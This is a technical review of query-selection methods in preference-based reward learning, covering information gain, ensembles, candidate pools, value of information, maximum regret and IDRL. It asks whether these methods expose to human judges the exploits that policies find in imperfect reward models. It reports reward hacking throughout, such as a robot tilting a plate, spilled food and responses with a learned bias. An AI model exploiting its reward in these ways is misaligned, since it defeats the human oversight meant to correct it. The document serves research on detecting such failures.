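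Choosing pairs by information gain was often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary reward learning. Over five runs, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 13.3 on a task with lava to avoid but lowered it from 12.9 to 7.3 on an empty grid, and the runs varied too much for either difference to mean much. Good runs differed from bad ones mainly in whether the reward model had learned the wrong feature. In three of the tasks, the wrong feature and the intended one did not coincide in about one training environment in ten, so the data contained counterexamples. Information gain still performed about the same as the baseline on those tasks.

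One variant used information gain to pick one recording at a time, then asked the human enough questions to rank it among all the earlier ones. Each placement implied comparisons with every recording already ranked. This variant had the highest average return on five of the six tasks, although Chen, Toyer and Shkurti call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The result suggests that the number of comparisons a learner gets from each answer may matter as much as which question it asks.

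Showing a judge the exploit may not be enough to fix it either. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues took ten recordings from the newest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, labelled each comparison correctly, and updated both the reward model and the policy. They repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

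### When no hypothesis is right

In Query C, all of the learner's hypotheses are wrong. Statisticians call this misspecification, and something as simple as a missing input can cause it. When Tien and colleagues left information about the food out of the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model, the trained robot spilled the food on the way and brought an empty spoon to the patient's mouth. It succeeded 4% of the time, against 97% when the reward model had that information. A policy that also lacked the information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing input caused the failure through the reward model.

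Choosing data makes misspecification more harmful, because the learner uses its faulty model twice, to interpret the answers and to decide which questions are worth asking. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the resulting error into parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best function that the learner could possibly fit, and f̂ the one it does fit. Then, averaged over the cases that matter,

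(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

Suppose the best available reward model overrates a response by 1 point. If the chosen data push the fitted model's score up by another half point, the squared error is 2.25, and if they push it down by half a point, the error is 0.25. Expected information gain doesn't account for the direction of the push or for whether the queries resemble the cases on which the model will be used. Tang and colleagues added terms for both and got better predictions in their experiments. However, their method needs to know what those cases will look like, and in reward learning they are whatever the policy ends up producing.

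Others have tried to make the gain itself more robust. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) warn that when the learner's model is misspecified, the rule can favour experiments that only look informative. They imagine an opponent who can alter the model within a fixed distance, and score each experiment by the lowest gain the opponent can force. This score is never higher than the ordinary gain, so it can lower the ranking of an overvalued question, but it leaves Query C at zero.

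Their approach also makes the learner more cautious about each answer, by raising P(y | θ) to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, an owner who rejected the tilted path in Query D would lift the third reward from 2% to 8%, rather than to 28%. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) similarly recommends assuming that answers are noisier. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a more robust loss, and reports that this tends to beat the standard method when the model is wrong. These methods improve what a learner concludes from its data, but they do not give it a reason to ask about something on which all its hypotheses agree.

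*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) comes closer, with a separate score for experiments that would detect a failure of the model. The score is high where rival models predict different data. It would pick out the tilted path only if someone had written down a rival reward in which the food matters.

### When disagreement does track error

Disagreement is still useful, because reward models do disagree about many of the strange outputs that policies produce. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their 25 models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but the correlation between their rankings fell during policy training. It fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. Given 16 responses, two models with different pretraining disagreed about which was best more than half the time. In one example,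 a single model gave a high score to an off-topic answer and the others marked it down. A learner that asked about that answer would have caught the mistake.

In another example, every member gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. The two examples differ in the source of the error. Disagreement tracks error when the cause varies between members, such as the random start or the sample of pretraining text, but not when they share the cause, which may be the comparisons, the available inputs, or a trick so simple that every model rewards it. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that short summaries were a trick of that kind, since varied pretraining hardly helped on the factual accuracy task.

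Ensembles can therefore remove much of the error and still leave the exploits that queries most need to expose. In Afrin and Shihab's comparison on school mathematics problems, five judges selected slightly better answers than one did and overrated them much less. But training against an ensemble pushes a policy towards whatever the members agree on rewarding. As the policy gives up the exploits that only some members reward, the remaining ones are increasingly those that disagreement does not reveal.

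### When the questions stop

The stopping rule makes this falsely reassuring. At a penalty of 0.1 bits per query, the plate-fetching learner with two hypotheses stops after two matching answers to Query A. It then assigns 99.7% probability to one reward, and the entropy of its belief has fallen from 1 bit to 0.03. But the owner has never seen the tilted path, which the policy will take every time.

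Adding the third reward exposes the exploit only half the time. Suppose an owner cares only about a level plate. Both paths in Query A keep the plate level, so the owner has no preference and answers at random. Half the time, the two answers to Query A agree. Query D is then worth 0.04 bits, too little to justify asking it, and the learner stops. The other half of the time, the answers conflict, which suggests they are random, so the learner's belief in the third reward rises to about 10%. Query D is then worth 0.29 bits, and the learner asks it after repeating Query A once more.

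Lowering the penalty would eventually lead the learner to ask Query D, but also many more questions about everything else. The learner would not ask Query C at any penalty above zero.

Putting a reliable bound on the error that an ensemble's members share takes a lot of outside data. Afrin and Shihab used outside checks on 80 pairs of answers to try to guarantee a limit on how far an ensemble could overrate the answer it selects. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the error variance they were trying to measure was typically 0.017. The guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

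A worst-case measure of what remains unknown would at least be harder to satisfy. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward that fits the feedback and measure how badly the best available choice could turn out under any of them. The measure doesn't use probabilities, so a reward that a Bayesian learner believes at 2% counts as much as one it believes at 49%. By this measure, the learner facing Query D could still lose a lot and has to keep asking until an answer rules out the third reward. So far, their algorithm handles only judging which of two policies is better. The measure also covers only the rewards that somebody has thought to include, and for the learner facing Query C it would put the possible loss from the tilted path at zero.

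## Where the candidate questions come from

An acquisition function only ranks the queries in the candidate pool. If Q is the pool and a(q) is the score of query q, the learner asks

q* = the member of Q with the largest a(q)

so an exploit that appears in no member of Q never reaches the human. This holds for information gain, for ensemble disagreement, for random choice, and even for a rule written by someone who already knows what the exploit is. If nobody has recorded the tilted path, for example, the plate-fetching learner cannot ask Query D.

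Answers about other behaviour may still correct the exploit. Suppose the pool contains a slow path on which the plate tips a little, and the owner rejects it. A learner that includes the level-plate reward among its hypotheses will then lower its score for the fast tilted path too. But this depends on the reward model generalising correctly, and the feeding robot's reward model generalised incorrectly when it learned to give higher scores for moving the spoon further back.

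### Four pools

| Pool | What it contains | When it contains an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Behaviour that somebody recorded before reward learning began | Only if the recorded behaviour already included it |
| Replay buffer | The policy's behaviour over the whole of training so far | Once the policy has tried it, though mixed with much older behaviour |
| Current policy's output | Fresh samples from the policy as it is now | Once the policy produces it often enough to turn up in a sample |
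| Synthesised behaviour | Behaviour that an optimiser constructs for the query | Possibly before the policy has found it |

Zhou and Biyik drew their queries from a fixed dataset. *OPRIDE* (2026), which also selects from recorded behaviour, warns that selecting queries by disagreement or information gain may refine the reward in regions irrelevant to the best policy. A fixed dataset also never grows, so it will not contain any new behaviour the policy develops later.

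For language models, the fixed dataset often consists of responses from the starting model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights such data during training, giving more weight to responses that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's output without any new labels. Each response's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. In the earlier example, an overrated feature grew from one response in a thousand to 96% of the output, so a labelled response with that feature would count more than 900 times as much as before. But about two times in three, 200 pairs from the starting model would contain no such response to reweight.

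Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a replay buffer of old experience so they can train the policy on it repeatedly. PEBBLE, a reward-learning method that many later robotics papers build on, also draws its queries from this buffer.

The alternative is to sample from the current policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the process for language models: train the reward model on the comparisons so far, update the policy, sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to label them, and repeat. The variety in each batch normally comes only from the randomness of the policy's sampling. Companies work roughly this way, since according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely stop after a single pass.

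The term "on-policy" can refer to two of these pools. Some papers on language models call comparisons on-policy when the responses come from the model that training starts from, while robotics research usually reserves the term for the current policy. The two are the same when training begins but diverge as the policy is updated, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* treats samples from the starting model as off-policy. A claim that on-policy queries catch or miss exploits is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the responses.

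### Early evidence from games and simulated robots

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested both the rule for choosing queries and the pool of candidates by changing one part of their system at a time. They used 700 simulated answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random. They called the disagreement rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally rank queries by the expected value of the information.

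The endless Pong rallies came from another of these tests, which used only queries from the start of training. The agent visits different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. Maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

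Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, continued this work on nine games. They chose clips uniformly at random because they found that using the ensemble's uncertainty estimates worked no better and slowed training. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play. In most runs, a program answered the queries using the game's true score.

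They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A finished reward model ought to make learning easier, but in no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback. In three games it did much worse. These are the scores that agents had reached in those games with continuing feedback, next to the scores of the same algorithm trained on the true reward:

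| Game | Learned reward, continuing feedback | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |

With the frozen model, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The model had learned from comparisons taken throughout a successful run, but a second agent that learned along a different route could still exploit it. Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to timing. The learned reward was a good match for the true one over 1,000 steps but a weaker match over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment.

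While feedback continued, they saw only temporary episodes of the predicted reward rising as the game score fell. They attribute this to exploits entering the pool as soon as they make up a noticeable share of the agent's play, so that the next answers can lower their predicted reward. Selecting questions at random was enough for this. However, the simulated judge had access to the true score, so these runs provide little evidence about exploits that would also fool a person.

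Random selection could not cover situations the agent never reached. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. Agents needed human demonstrations to get far enough to produce clips worth comparing.

Both teams also asked questions less often as training went on. In the runs by Ibarz and colleagues, the rate fell to about an eleventh of its initial value by the end, and roughly half of the 6,300 later comparisons came in the first quarter of training. This schedule helps the reward model early on, but it leaves the fewest questions for the end of training, when the policy has had the most time to find an exploit.

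### Queries about behaviour the policy has left behind

Carefully chosen queries often do no better than random ones. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this is because many of the chosen queries are about behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce. The answers may improve the reward model on average, but in places that make little difference to the policy.

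Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to cross a flat space from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. The learner gets eight queries, each comparing two five-step segments of movement, and it picks the first query at random. For the rest, the researchers compared three ways of choosing: at random from the replay buffer, by ensemble disagreement, and from recent behaviour only. The random and disagreement queries typically fell outside the region that the current policy visited. The agent learned the task much better with queries from recent behaviour.

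They found the same pattern on three simulated walking and running tasks. The segments that PEBBLE selected had a low probability under the current policy. Restricting its pool to recent behaviour, with no other change, raised that probability and considerably improved the agent's performance.

Their full method, QPA, keeps only the last ten trajectories in the pool for most tasks. It picks pairs from them at random and uses a single reward model, so it has no measure of uncertainty. It also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. With 100 queries on a walking task, QPA reached an average true reward of 803. PEBBLE with disagreement queries reached 389, and an agent trained on the true reward reached 949. QPA had a higher average than PEBBLE on all nine benchmark tasks, but some of the differences were small compared with the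 variation between runs. For example, QPA opened a drawer in 65% of trials and PEBBLE in 58%, with standard deviations of more than 40 percentage points for both.

Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, to see whether a wider search would find high-reward behaviour, but performance on the locomotion tasks declined. They point out that random draws from the buffer find such behaviour only by chance, and the other draws waste the human's time.

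A simple bound supports their approach. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the situations that the current policy visits, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Let α be the average error that the learning algorithm makes when it estimates long-run value from the learned reward. Then

average error in the estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in value. A reward model that is accurate for current behaviour is therefore enough to evaluate the current policy. But training changes the policy, and the bound does not cover the new behaviour. The reward error on an undiscovered exploit can be very large without affecting ε.

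Even when the pool includes an exploit, the answers won't correct it if the judge ranks it highly. On a running task, the simulated judge ranked a robot that was lying down but still moving forward above one that was standing still, because the hand-written reward behind its answers counted only forward speed. Robots trained on such answers sometimes rolled over. When two people answered 100 queries instead, the robot ran more naturally.

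### Exploits the policy has not found yet

Restricting the pool to current behaviour ensures that it includes any exploit the policy uses often, but excludes exploits the policy has yet to find. Leaving these out may do little harm while people are still answering queries, because they can mark an exploit down when it appears, but it matters more if the queries stop first. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the policy kept training after the last answer, and nobody would have seen anything it discovered after that.

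A narrow pool can also hold back ordinary learning. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) argues that QPA creates blind spots in the reward model and can trap the agent in a mediocre solution. As the policy settles, the segments in each pair become more alike, so each answer adds less information and people make more mistakes. Hu and colleagues also suspected that a very small buffer produces pairs that are too similar.

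PB² widens the pool by training several agents together. One agent maximises the learned reward. The others also get a bonus for behaving in ways that let a separate network tell the agents apart, but only while their learned reward stays above a set fraction of the first agent's. Human judges then compare segments from different agents. This kind of diversity is promising for finding exploits because the agents spread out over behaviour that the reward model rates highly, and low-scoring behaviour would contain few exploits.

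Driss and colleagues also tried to get this diversity from reward uncertainty, by giving each agent its own reward model from an ensemble. The reward models were so similar that the agents overlapped heavily, and the results were much like QPA's. So an ensemble whose members are too similar can narrow the pool as well as distort the ranking. These experiments used simulated answers and measured how well the agents learned, so they do not show how many exploits a population would add to the pool.

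Other ways of widening the pool seem less suited to exploits. *SENIOR* (2025) gives a robot a bonus that grows with the ratio

density of a state in the preference data / density of that state in the robot's own experience

The bonus leads the robot towards states that people favour but that it seldom visits. An exploit that has never appeared in a comparison has a low density in the preference data, so it receives only a small bonus.

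### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of repeatedly labelling the latest policy's output. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model marked the better answer in each pair. They trained a new reward model (70 million parameters in the main experiments) on these labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They used no acquisition function, so any improvement had to come from the pool, the number of comparisons or the training procedure.

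In the first round, with comparisons from the starting model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. This held even when the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons and the policy restarted from the starting model. In that version the reward model had as many labels as in the first round, but they came from an optimised policy. This is good evidence that the pool matters by itself, although Wolf and colleagues ran this version only four times, against eight for the others.

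Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Much of the advantage probably came from having more data, since the pooled set contained 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all the rounds but kept the total number of comparisons constant, the result was only slightly better than using the newest round alone. Combining the reward models from different rounds did not match pooling the data, although it came close with larger reward models of 160 million parameters.

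The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy in the policy's output, which had become less varied. This loss also harms the pool of candidate questions, because the next round's comparisons come from the same policy.

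The gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design. More rounds would not necessarily remove it. In theory, the process could settle on a reward model that stays the same after another round of policy optimisation, labelling and retraining. The standard proof of convergence requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's output. Wolf and colleagues note that policy training generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can have a very different optimal policy.

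A fresh batch can also contain many responses with an exploit but few or no comparisons that test it. If a fraction p of the policy's responses contain the exploit, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of randomly drawn pairs compare a response that has it with one that doesn't, and this falls to zero as p approaches 1.

| Responses with the exploit | Pairs with it on one side only | Pairs with it on both sides |
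|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | almost none |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 96% | 7.7% | 92% |

When both responses contain the exploit, the judge has to choose between them on other grounds. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a case of this in a language model with a learned bias. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four fresh responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and these rankings were added to the existing comparisons. Nearly every fresh response had the bias, so most of the new pairs had it in both responses. The bias did weaken in later rounds, but the paper attributes this to dilution, since the new pairs reduced the share of comparisons in which only the preferred response was biased. This did not require the judge to reject the bias, and the policy's win rate improved less than before.

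Drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the starting model would avoid this problem. In the 96% case, about 96% of such pairs would have the exploit in only one response.

### Pool and rule together

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, design the pool and the rule separately. For each trajectory τ in the replay buffer, they add up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions:

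O(τ) = Σ log π(action | state)

DUO samples only trajectories that score above the buffer's average, and favours those with the highest scores. Old behaviour can therefore stay in the pool as long as the current policy might still produce it. From the resulting pairs, DUO selects those on which three reward models' predictions differ most, then removes near-duplicates.

Each of these steps improved learning on the simulated tasks, so a selection rule can help once the pool is relevant. In a small user study, one person answered 150 queries to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up.

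But before ranking the pairs, DUO discards every pair in which all the reward models score the same side higher. This avoids unnecessary questions if the models are right. If they all overrate an exploit, as in Query C, the policy will keep adding it to the pool and the filter will discard every pair that compares it with something better.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the pool and the rule each contribute. Suppose an exploit occurs in 0.1% of the starting model's responses and 5% of the current policy's, and the human answers 30 queries. The learner either draws 30 pairs at random or, like the system of Christiano and colleagues, ranks ten times as many and asks the top 30. The chance that the human sees the exploit at least once is then:

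| Selection rule | Pairs from the starting model | Pairs from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6% | 95% |
| Rule that always ranks the exploit first | 45% | nearly 100% |
| Rule that always ranks the exploit last | 0% | nearly 0% |

With these numbers, switching to the current policy's output helps more than applying even a perfect selection rule to the starting model's output. The experiments suggest the same, although they measured performance, not how many exploits people saw. In the studies by Ibarz, Hu and Wolf and their colleagues, the improvements came with random selection from newer behaviour. A good selection rule helps most while the exploit is still rare. Selecting badly can cancel the whole benefit of a good pool.

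## Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour instead of on parameters

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward equally, but some of that uncertainty does not affect the policy because every plausible value leads to the same behaviour. Even a small amount of remaining uncertainty, however, may determine whether the policy settles on an exploit. Several rules for choosing queries therefore measure how much an answer could change the policy's behaviour.

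### Bits and consequences

Suppose the plate-fetching learner measures reward in seconds of the owner's time. It does not know how much the owner values getting the plate, and considers eight values equally likely, from 10 to 80 seconds in steps of 10. This is 3 bits of uncertainty. The learner also assigns a 10% probability to the owner caring whether the plate stays level, in which case tilting it reduces the reward by 15 seconds. This adds 0.47 bits. The tilted path takes 3 seconds and the level path takes 5.

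The plate's value never changes the best behaviour, because even a plate worth 10 seconds justifies a 5-second trip. The doubt about tilting does affect it. The tilted path has an expected loss of 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.5 seconds, slightly less than that of the level path, so the policy tilts the plate every time.

In query E, the owner chooses between waiting 45 seconds for the plate and going without it. In query F, the owner chooses between the tilted path and the level one. The owner picks the better option 95% of the time.

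| | Query E | Query F |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the unknown it concerns | 3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.71 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Value of information | 0 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

Information gain ranks Query E first. Follow-up questions can keep halving the remaining values, so the learner would ask at least three questions about the plate's value before asking Query F. None of those answers would change the robot's path.

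The last row uses an older measure from decision analysis. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it as

value of information = expected reward of the best choice after the answer − expected reward of the best choice now

For Query F, the owner picks the level path with probability 14%. The robot then switches to that path, at a cost of 5 seconds. Otherwise it keeps tilting the plate, at an expected cost of 3.09 seconds. The average cost is 3.36 seconds, about 1.1 less than the current 4.5. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) applies the same idea to the best action in a robot's current situation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses "value of information" differently, to mean ensemble disagreement or information gain.

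Unlike information gain, the value of information depends on how much harm an exploit does. If the learner gave only a 1% probability to tilting causing a 150-second loss, the information gain from Query F would fall to 0.04 bits, while the query's value would rise to 1.3 seconds.

But the measure counts only the effect of the next answer. With a possible loss of 15 seconds and a belief below about 0.8%, no single answer to Query F would make the robot change paths, so the query's value is exactly zero. The learner would therefore never ask for a first answer, even though two answers together might change the path.

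Another option is to keep measuring information in bits, but to measure information about the best behaviour instead of the parameters. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare possible outcomes for patients. The learner picks the query that gives the most information about the share of patients for whom treatment is preferable, since this number alone determines the best policy. If we likewise measure information about which path is best, Query E gives none and Query F gives 0.30 bits.

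### Showing the best behaviour under two rewards

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, build queries directly from optimal behaviour. Their learner takes two plausible rewards, finds the best path under each, and asks the human to choose between the two paths. Regret measures how bad it would be to follow one reward if the other were true:

regret(A, B) = cost under B of A's best path / cost under B of B's best path

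If A's best path costs 12 by B's standard and B's own best path costs 10, the regret is 1.2. The learner picks the pair with the highest

score(A, B) = P(A) × P(B) × [regret(A, B) + regret(B, A)]

In the plate example, two rewards that differ only in the plate's value have the same best path, so they give the learner nothing to compare. The learner therefore starts with Query F, which comes from two rewards that differ on tilting.

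Wilde and Smith's group compared the maximum-regret rule with information gain in three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten queries each. They measured error as how much worse the learned path was than the best one. In a driving task with four features, the two rules did about equally well, although information gain came closer to the true weights. With more features, information gain still had a median error of about 5% after ten queries, while three-quarters of the maximum-regret runs had an error close to zero after eight.

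The difference was larger for a mobile robot with 19 unknown weights. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs within five queries, but information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Neither rule estimated the weights well. Both rules chose from the same set of optimal paths in this task, so the advantage came from the rule rather than from better candidates.

The queries were also easier to answer, because the two paths usually differed a lot in cost. In the first driving task, the simulated user answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% of the queries chosen by information gain. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule with people. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) got worse results from maximum regret and could not establish why, because the original code was not public.

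Maximum regret is useful for exposure mainly because it can show an exploit before the policy has learned it. This only requires one plausible reward that makes the exploit optimal and another that favours something else. If every plausible reward favours tilting, as in Query C, both paths will have a tilted plate.

Finding the best behaviour under each reward also takes a lot of computation. Wilde and colleagues prepared 200 rewards and their best paths in advance for the driving tasks. For a language model, each reward would need its own policy training run. A weaker optimiser would need less computation, but it might miss the exploits that full policy training later finds. Even in the driving tasks, the optimiser sometimes returned poor paths, so the researchers checked its paths against a table of stored ones.

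### Learning only what separates the candidate policies

Lindner and colleagues also start from optimal behaviour, but their queries do not have to show optimal behaviour. Their example is a robot that gathers food and can take only four steps. Two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner trying to reduce its uncertainty about every item would ask about all four.

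Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), samples several rewards from the learner's belief and trains a candidate policy on each. Let G(π) be the total reward that policy π will earn. IDRL then takes two steps:

1. Find the two candidate policies with the largest entropy in G(π₁) − G(π₂).
2. Ask the query with the largest information gain about that difference.

Information gain about which policy is best would be a more direct target, but it is usually impossible to compute. Maximising it would also use queries to choose between policies that are almost equally good.

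In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. All the rules chose from the same pool of clips, which covered the whole corridor, and a simulated expert rated 20 of them. The table shows how much less reward the resulting policy earned than the best policy, so lower is better.

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
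| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated for every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Information gain did no better than random choice here because it spread its queries over the whole corridor. IDRL first queried clips near the start, where the early policies stayed, then clips farther along as the policies improved. IDRL took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the other rules.

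The results were less consistent when the reward model was a neural network. Across eight standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of this variation came from the candidate pool.

IDRL chooses queries based on its candidate policies, which should help to expose exploits. But the rewards it samples to produce those policies may not include one in which tilting matters. With five candidate policies, as in most of the experiments, and a 10% probability that tilting matters, there is a 59% chance that all five tilt the plate. IDRL then has no basis for choosing a query about tilting in that round. Fresh samples in later rounds make up for this, unless the probability is very small.

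IDRL also found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall. It leaves errors uncorrected in regions that none of its candidate policies visit, and a policy trained later on the finished reward could still reach them. Lindner and colleagues warn that the method may not suit a reward meant for use in other environments.

### A general formula for rewards that behave alike

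Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid the need for an optimiser. The designer supplies a function f(θ, θ′) that is higher the more alike two rewards are in the ways that matter. The best query is the one after which the rewards that remain plausible should be most alike. With θ and θ′ drawn independently from the current belief, its score is

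score = sum over answers y of: average of [P(y | θ) P(y | θ′) f(θ, θ′)] / P(y)

Pairs of rewards that both predicted an answer count for more, because the answer makes them more plausible. The learner can use the same sample of rewards for every query, without updating its belief for each possible answer.

In the plate example, let f be 0 if two rewards favour the same path and −1 if they do not. At present, two rewards drawn from the belief favour different paths 18% of the time. Query F should lower this to 7%, and Query E would leave it unchanged.

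Information gain is the special case of the formula where f(θ, θ′) is log P(θ | y), the logarithm of the learner's belief in θ after the answer. Since this f does not depend on θ′, averaging P(y | θ′) over θ′ gives P(y), which cancels the denominator. This leaves the average of log P(θ | y) over rewards and answers, which is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The current entropy is the same for every query, so the query with the largest information gain scores highest. This f never compares θ with θ′, so the score does not reflect whether two rewards lead to the same behaviour.

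Ellis and colleagues tested three measures of similarity:

- Log-likelihood: how well each reward predicts the answers that the other would give to a reference set of queries.
- EPIC distance: a distance between rewards that ignores certain changes that leave the best policy the same.
- ρ-projection: how similarly two rewards divide probability among a reference set of behaviours, in proportion to e^reward.

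The researchers asked queries in one domain and tested the learned reward in another, using simulated answers throughout. In one task, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the reward was then tested on a different make of arm. In another, the learner compared Reddit comments giving veterinary advice and then judged comments about philosophy. The new rules beat information gain in all three test domains, by up to 85%.

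Whether such a rule exposes an exploit depends on f. If the reference set comes from the starting model, it may contain no exploits, in which case rewards that disagree only about exploits will look the same. Drawing the set from the current policy's output instead would direct the queries to what the policy does now.

ρ-projection seems the best suited of the three, because it gives most weight to high-scoring behaviour. Suppose one reward puts an exploit 5 points above 99 other behaviours and another puts it level with them. The exploit gets 60% of the probability under the first reward and 1% under the second, so the two look very different. Log-likelihood would count the exploit only in the reference queries that include it. Ellis and colleagues did not test this, and they leave the extension to deep neural networks for future work.

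### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

All of these rules give less weight to a reward that the learner considers unlikely. The worst-case approach of Lazzati and Metelli does not. They define the information gain of a query as the amount by which it lowers the worst possible loss, and choose the query that guarantees the largest reduction whatever the answer:

worst-case gain = smallest reduction in the worst possible loss, over all answers

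In the plate example, the tilted path could turn out 13 seconds worse than the best path, and the level path only 2 seconds worse. A robot that must choose one path would therefore take the level one, avoiding the exploit before anyone answers a question. Either answer to Query F would remove the 2-second loss, whereas no answer to Query E would reduce it.

The drawback is that each answer is a strict constraint on the reward, so if the owner chose the tilted path by mistake, the learner would permanently discard the correct reward and start tilting. The guarantee can also make a useful query score zero, because one uninformative answer can cancel the benefit of the other. Lazzati and Metelli define this rule in an appendix and do not test it.

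### Restoring doubt about badly taught features

A learner may give the correct reward a low probability because somebody taught it badly. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first learns from human demonstrations, which may show some features of a task well and neglect others. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee past a laptop may take little notice of how close the mug comes to a person. The robot can then become confident in the wrong weight for that distance.

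The method keeps the information gain rule but changes the robot's belief. An earlier technique uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features they taught poorly. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the others, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the poorly taught features, so information gain selects queries about them. If this raised the probability that tilting matters from 0.1% to 50%, the gain from Query F would rise from 0.004 to 0.71 bits.

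In simulation, the learned rewards led to better behaviour than those from standard information gain. The improvement averaged 13.0% after five queries and reached 30.8% in the best case. The method also did better than one that left the belief unchanged and measured information gain only about the poorly taught features. In a study with 12 people, resetting the belief and telling participants which feature to watch each helped significantly, but the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features.

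This is the only one of these methods designed to correct a confident error, and it depends on a language model correctly judging which features are irrelevant. If the model judged tilting irrelevant, the robot would become more certain that tilting does not matter, and choosing queries by information gain would make questions about tilting even less likely. Telling people what to watch carries a similar risk, since someone watching the distance to the laptop may overlook the tilt.

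Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated movements because running arbitrary movements on a real robot would need a safety filter, which would let through only acceptable behaviour. They cite evidence that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate behaviour that people would reject.

### When the correct reward seems unlikely

The rules' scores for Query F change in different ways as the learner becomes less confident that tilting matters. The maximum-regret scores here use differences in seconds instead of ratios, with the plate's value treated as known.

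| Measure for Query F | Belief 10% | Belief 0.1% | Belief zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.30 bits | 0.004 bits | 0 |
| Value of information | 1.1 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum-regret score | 1.35 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Chance that IDRL's five rewards include one against tilting | 41% | 0.5% | 0 |
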